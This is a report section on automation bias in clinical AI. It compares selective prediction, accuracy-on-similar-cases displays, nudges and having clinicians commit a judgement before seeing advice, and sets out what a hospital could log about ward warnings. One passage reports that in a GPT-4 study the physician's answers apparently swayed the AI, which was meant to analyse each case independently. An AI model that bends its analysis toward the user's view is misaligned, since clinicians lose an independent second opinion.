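The closest test with clinicians involved withholding some of the model's advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure, the condition used in their 2023 trial. A model made a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. One group saw all the predictions. For the other, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

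The table covers the predictions that the software would hide, about 89% of which were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the rise in unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily.

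The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups properly.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, but clinicians on a ward don't yet have those diagnoses. A tree's disagreement with the network is a much weaker sign of error. An agreement check would also hide only the explanation and leave the warning on the screen, so doctors may react differently. Still, the result is a reason not to leave the explanation's space blank. It might be safer to show a line saying that the tree doesn't explain this warning and that the warning still stands.

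### The model's record on similar patients

Another approach is to tell clinicians how often the model has been right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for physicians, based on a study with 272 participants in which showing an AI's record on similar cases improved decisions but showing its overall accuracy did not.

The participants in the original experiment, described in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a random forest that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. After every answer, they learned whether they had been right.

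Behzad and colleagues found similar cases by training a decision tree to predict where the forest would make mistakes. The tree learned whether the forest's answers were right, so it is not a surrogate, which would learn the answers themselves. Each endpoint held a group of similar people, and the screen showed the forest's accuracy for that group, for example 82.5%.

| What participants saw | Right answers |
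|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they got one or two more answers right out of 40. The record on similar people was no better than an ordinary confidence score, which is much easier to produce.

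Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the confidence score and the record were either both above 80% or both below it, so participants never saw a confident prediction with a poor record. The original results therefore don't support Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

In half of the forest's eight mistakes, both figures were misleadingly high. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the record made the odds that people followed these mistakes about 1.9 times as high, and adding the confidence score made them 2.8 times as high. In the other half, the figures were low, and the odds fell by 45% with the record and 39% with the score. The small advantages of the record over the score could be due to chance. People adjusted their reliance to the figure they saw, so they avoided more mistakes when it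 was informative but followed more when it was misleading.

A ward could use the same method on its warnings, but it would need many past cases. If 7 of the last 50 warnings about similar patients came before a deterioration, the observed rate is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The record also counts a warning as false if a doctor's visit kept the patient well. Warnings about patients whom staff treat very successfully would therefore have a poor record, and showing that record on the screen would encourage doctors to ignore the warnings that had worked best.

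### Nudges and softer advice

Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the registry record of a randomised trial that began in January 2026. The trial tests whether a nudge, which changes how people see a choice without removing any option, makes physicians less likely to accept wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The nudge shows the model's baseline accuracy as a number and its confidence in each case as a colour.

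The trial is listed as recruiting, with 50 planned participants, and its record includes no results. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent of the trial's first part did not improve accuracy, but the equivalent of its second part did. Because the trial combines the two parts, it can't show which one caused any effect. A reassuring colour beside a wrong answer could also make physicians more likely to accept that answer, as high confidence scores did with the lay participants.

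In the experiment on difficult sepsis cases by Sivaraman and colleagues, there was little sign that offering physicians several options, instead of one recommendation, made their reliance follow the quality of the advice. Physicians who saw the options chose good plans from the AI's list 57.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for physicians without AI. But they also chose poor plans from the list more often, 17.8% of the time compared with 1.8%, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

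### Judging the patient before seeing the advice

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing a model's advice can compare the two. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

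When the AI reported a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who gave their own answers first agreed 65% of the time. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's.

On the findings that experts tend to agree about, committing first raised radiologists' accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If those figures are correct, committing first raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

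Committing first took the radiologists no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But it seems to have made them less open to other views. When they reported a finding that the AI had not, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. They also found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%, although that difference could be due to chance.

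Two experiments with physicians also found no clear gain in accuracy when physicians made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In the skin disease study by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same in either order, although seeing the advice first led more physicians to defer to it. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a judgement first, to protect their independence. According to Zewe, the AI could then suggest other conditions to consider.

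Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through a written case themselves. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85% overall and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so a workflow that made physicians more independent of it could easily lower their scores.

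Committing first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, though this difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At that rate, 60 warnings would take doctors an extra hour and a half.

Another problem in the transcripts is that the physician's answers seem to have influenced the AI, which was supposed to analyse each case before considering them. Something similar could happen with a deterioration model that reads nurses' notes if staff recorded their first judgement where the model could see it.

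On a ward, the warning often prompts the doctor to think about the patient, so she can't commit to a judgement before it arrives. After seeing it, she could examine the patient or check the vital signs, then record how worried she is before opening the explanatory tree. This would protect her judgement from a misleading tree, but not from the warning itself. Recording her concern would have to be very quick, perhaps a single tap, for a patient who may need intensive care within hours.

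### What a hospital could log

A hospital can't predict from any of these experiments what its own staff will do, so it needs a record of each warning that links the model's advice to the clinician's response and the patient's outcome.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Advice | The score, the time, the model version and the patient data it used |
| Explanation | Exactly what the screen showed, and whether anyone opened it |
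| Fidelity for this patient | The tree's own estimate, and how both models respond when the tree's main reason changes |
| Decision | The doctor's first judgement, if she gave one, what staff did and when, and the reason for any override |
| Outcome | What staff found at the bedside, and whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours |

The bedside finding matters because a patient who stays well after treatment may have needed the warning. The hospital should also keep the scores of patients who got no warning, so that it can count those whom both the model and the staff missed. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when it is and isn't useful to clinicians. A log of overrides alone would also fail to capture this.

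If doctors record a first judgement, the hospital can count how often advice changed a right judgement to a wrong one, and the reverse. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that changes from right to wrong were rare. But clinicians using the AI listed the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, while the AI alone did so in 77.1%. So in at least about a fifth of cases the AI listed the right diagnosis and the clinician didn't, which a count of only the harm from wrong advice would have missed.

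The hospital could also use the log to measure the tree's effect, by hiding the tree for a random half of the warnings. Suppose there are 600 warnings in a year, and the tree and the network disagree on 125 in each half. If staff override 75 of the 125 when the tree is hidden and 95 of the 125 when they can see it, showing the tree has led to about 20 more overrides.

Whether those overrides were appropriate depends on how the patients fared. If 12 of the 75 patients and 12 of the 95 deteriorated, the tree probably helped staff reject 20 more false warnings. If 15 of the 95 deteriorated instead, it probably led them to reject three more correct warnings and 17 more false ones. One year of data is too little to distinguish 12 from 15 reliably, so hospitals that use the same model would have to combine their logs.
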